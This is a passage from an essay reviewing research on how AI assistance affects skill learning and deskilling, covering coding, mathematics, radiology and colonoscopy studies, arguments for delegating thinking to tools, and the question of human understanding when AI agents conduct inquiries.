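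Scores range from −300 to 300. Among students who took the test without AI, those trained with it scored about 22 points higher than those with ordinary training. Among students with ordinary training, having AI during the test added about 60 points. Students who had AI in both stages scored highest.

AI therefore helped more as a tool than as a tutor, but the benefit of tutoring remained when students worked without AI. One test after a short workshop can't show how long it would last. Worryingly, despite their higher scores, students who had AI only in training or only in the test missed more of the actual cancers, although they were more often right when they diagnosed cancer. Only students who had AI in both stages improved on both measures.

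Training with AI also made students better at using its advice. When the system was right, students trained with it rejected its diagnosis in 15.5% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the others. When it was wrong, both groups rejected its diagnosis about two-thirds of the time. He and colleagues infer that the training improved the students' understanding of the task, because familiarity alone should also have made them accept more of the system's wrong advice.

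The annotated scans may simply have been better teaching material. An expert could have drawn the same outlines by hand, and the experiment had no group that saw human annotations. Either way, the workshop system showed students what to look for, while the ordinary mathematics chatbot could do their exercises for them. This difference could explain why AI-supported training helped in one experiment and did harm in the other, although the experiments also differed in subject, length and the age of the students.

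### Six ways of learning to code

Professional programmers often learn new skills while they have work to finish. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment on this, conducted for Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could consult an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could produce the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

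The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the others about 65%. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though reports of the study usually put it at 17%. The gap was largest for questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Screen recordings showed how people had used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

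| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
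| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI. The other 12 averaged 33%, so they account for the whole gap. The people who gave the assistant much of the verifier's role scored lowest and were also the slowest. The two people who scored highest let the assistant generate the code and then worked to understand it, much as the second engineer could have done with the draft report.

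These comparisons are only suggestive because the groups were tiny and people chose their own way of working. Better programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't show that the patterns caused the scores. The overall gap is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the assistant. A likely reason for the gap is that the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later. The researchers had also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have discouraged AI users from stopping to learn.

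An employer who sees only the finished program can't tell which kind of user wrote it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice site that didn't prevent AI use. Stronger signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to the teams of two major contests. The study's explanation is that entry to such contests depends on a person's own skill, so it selects people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. These are correlations, but they suggest that an occasional test without AI could reveal a difference between the two engineers that their reports don't show.

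### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Failing to learn a skill is different from losing one. The main evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 highly experienced doctors at four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting growths. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found growths in 28.4% of the 795 earlier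 examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who had got used to AI became less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. But their figures could also mean that patients in the later period had fewer adenomas. Examinations with AI in that period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the rate the doctors had achieved without AI beforehand, although many randomised trials had reported that AI helps doctors find adenomas.

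Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the study had no data on this. The drop was largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, so part of it may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

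An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also cautioned against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

A Norwegian trial then measured what happened after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

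| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The data for the experienced doctors are compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

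Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Perhaps the Polish doctors kept their skill but paid less attention on days without AI. Researchers could test this by having such a group stop using AI altogether and checking whether detection recovered.

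AI may even help beginners build lasting skill in this field. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI later performed better on their own than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

The evidence that AI erodes experts' skill is therefore much weaker than the evidence from the randomised mathematics and coding experiments that it can keep learners from acquiring skill. The greater risk may be to the people who replace today's experts, which fits Bainbridge's concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators.

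### The case for delegation

One could object that this overrates what people can do alone. The engineer has never tested the theory of bending or made her own measuring gauge. If she could know only what she had worked out herself, she would know very little. Delegation lets her reach sound conclusions about far more bridges.

A more radical reply is that a tool can be part of a thinker's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue this in *The Extended Mind* (1998), using the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes that the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. On this view, testing the second engineer without her AI system is as unfair as testing Otto without his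 notebook.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) apply this idea to AI in *AI as Part of Self*. They point out that writing and calculation aids often reorganised human thought without weakening it, and they blame the present danger on unstructured delegation rather than delegation itself. Li and Zheng similarly propose that people increasingly learn by constructing knowledge together with AI systems, which would mean that an exam without AI tests only the person's part in that process.

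Otto wrote each entry in his notebook himself, after accepting it as true, whereas an AI system gives the engineer conclusions she has never considered. Clark and Chalmers noted that Otto had already accepted the entries, although they were unsure whether this was necessary for the notebook to count as part of his mind. They also counted his automatic trust in the notebook in its favour. That trust is reasonable because the entries stay as he wrote them, but the same habit with an AI system is automation bias. The more automatically the engineer trusts the system, the more nearly it meets this condition for being part of her mind, and the less likely she is to notice when it is wrong.

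Even if a person and a system can know something together, somebody has to notice when they fail. Kuhn and colleagues describe the classic example of a ship's navigation team, in which no member knows the ship's position because the knowledge is spread across people, charts and instruments. If the chart shows deep water and the depth gauge shows rocks, the ship is safe only if someone sees the conflict and can act on it.

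Delegation may also free effort for another role. An engineer who no longer drafts reports could spend the afternoon measuring steel. Kuhn and colleagues accept that delegating routine work is generally harmless, and they object only to delegating the thinking through which people learn. But a person benefits from freed time only if delegation actually saves time and she uses it well. In the coding experiment, people with AI spent less time writing code, but much of the time they saved went to composing requests and understanding the replies.

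The case for delegation therefore depends on people being able to notice when a system fails and stop relying on it. A system that rarely fails can make them worse at noticing. Kuhn and colleagues report a 2026 study by Bauer and colleagues in which people who saw a system's errors early on relied on it appropriately and kept their own skill, while those who didn't see them relied on it too much. An engineer whose system works perfectly for a year may be less prepared when it does fail than one whose system failed in the first week.

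Kuhn and colleagues recommend letting people switch the assistance off, or requiring them to work without it from time to time, so that withdrawal remains possible. The Norwegian doctors could go back to working without AI because they already knew how, but a programmer who has never learned to use Trio lacks that earlier skill. Someone other than the person who relies on the system can keep the skill instead. A council can manage with engineers who no longer calculate by hand if it can call on a specialist who does. But if every council assumes it can call on one, there may be too few specialists when a fault in a widely used system affects all the councils at once.

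### When agents run the inquiry

In the experiments above, people were still working on the problem themselves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that pursue questions without sustained human input and change the information that other people rely on. Such agents might run experiments, report news or reorganise archives. Marchal and colleagues warn that people might stop reviewing the agents' work critically.

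They call these systems epistemic agents in a broad sense taken from the philosophers Gunn and Lynch. An agent in this sense acts on purpose to change what is known, for example by adding to a shared body of knowledge. In the narrow sense, epistemic agency means reflecting on and questioning one's own beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether AI systems can do this. Poudyal instead says that AI systems have functional agency, the ability to do things that affect other activities, and reserves epistemic agency for people who take part in creating, evaluating and justifying knowledge.

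*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people should keep "reflective control" of every inquiry. It says models are good at finding patterns and forming hypotheses, but their outputs are not knowledge because the models don't reflect on them or commit themselves to them. It therefore recommends systems that support inquiry without claiming authority. Even if the paper is right about models, it doesn't specify how much of an inquiry a person must follow to be in control of it.

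Suppose agents monitor all the council's bridges, decide which to inspect, send drones to measure the steel, and report that a bridge needs a limit of 180 kilonewtons. The engineer reads the report and believes it. If the agents are reliable and she has good reason to think so, she knows what the limit should be, just as she knows the strength of a steel sample from a laboratory's report. She can know this without performing any of the four roles, in the same way that most people know roughly how far away the sun is without having proposed, criticised or verified the figure.

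The council may also want her to explain why the limit is 180 and what would change it, and for that she needs to understand the reasons. She can do this without having generated the answer herself, just as a mathematician can understand a theorem by working through a colleague's proof. Someone else can also raise the objections, and the power to sign the report adds nothing to her understanding. But she can't entirely give up the role of verifier, because she has to work through the steps the conclusion depends on, including why PL/4 applies to this bridge.

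Machine verification is not a full substitute for following a proof. Breitner recounts that mathematicians used a Lean kernel to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. A mathematician who has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one can therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but she still has to follow the argument to know why.

The engineer won't have time to follow every step for hundreds of bridges. She could work through a few reports in full and defer to the agents on the rest. She would then know the reasons for some limits and only the figures for others. If she only sets the agents' questions and signs their answers, she is like a client who has commissioned a survey. She may be right to believe the results, but she would have to ask someone else to explain them. If no one but the agents could explain them, people would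 know the limits for all the bridges but not the reasons for them.
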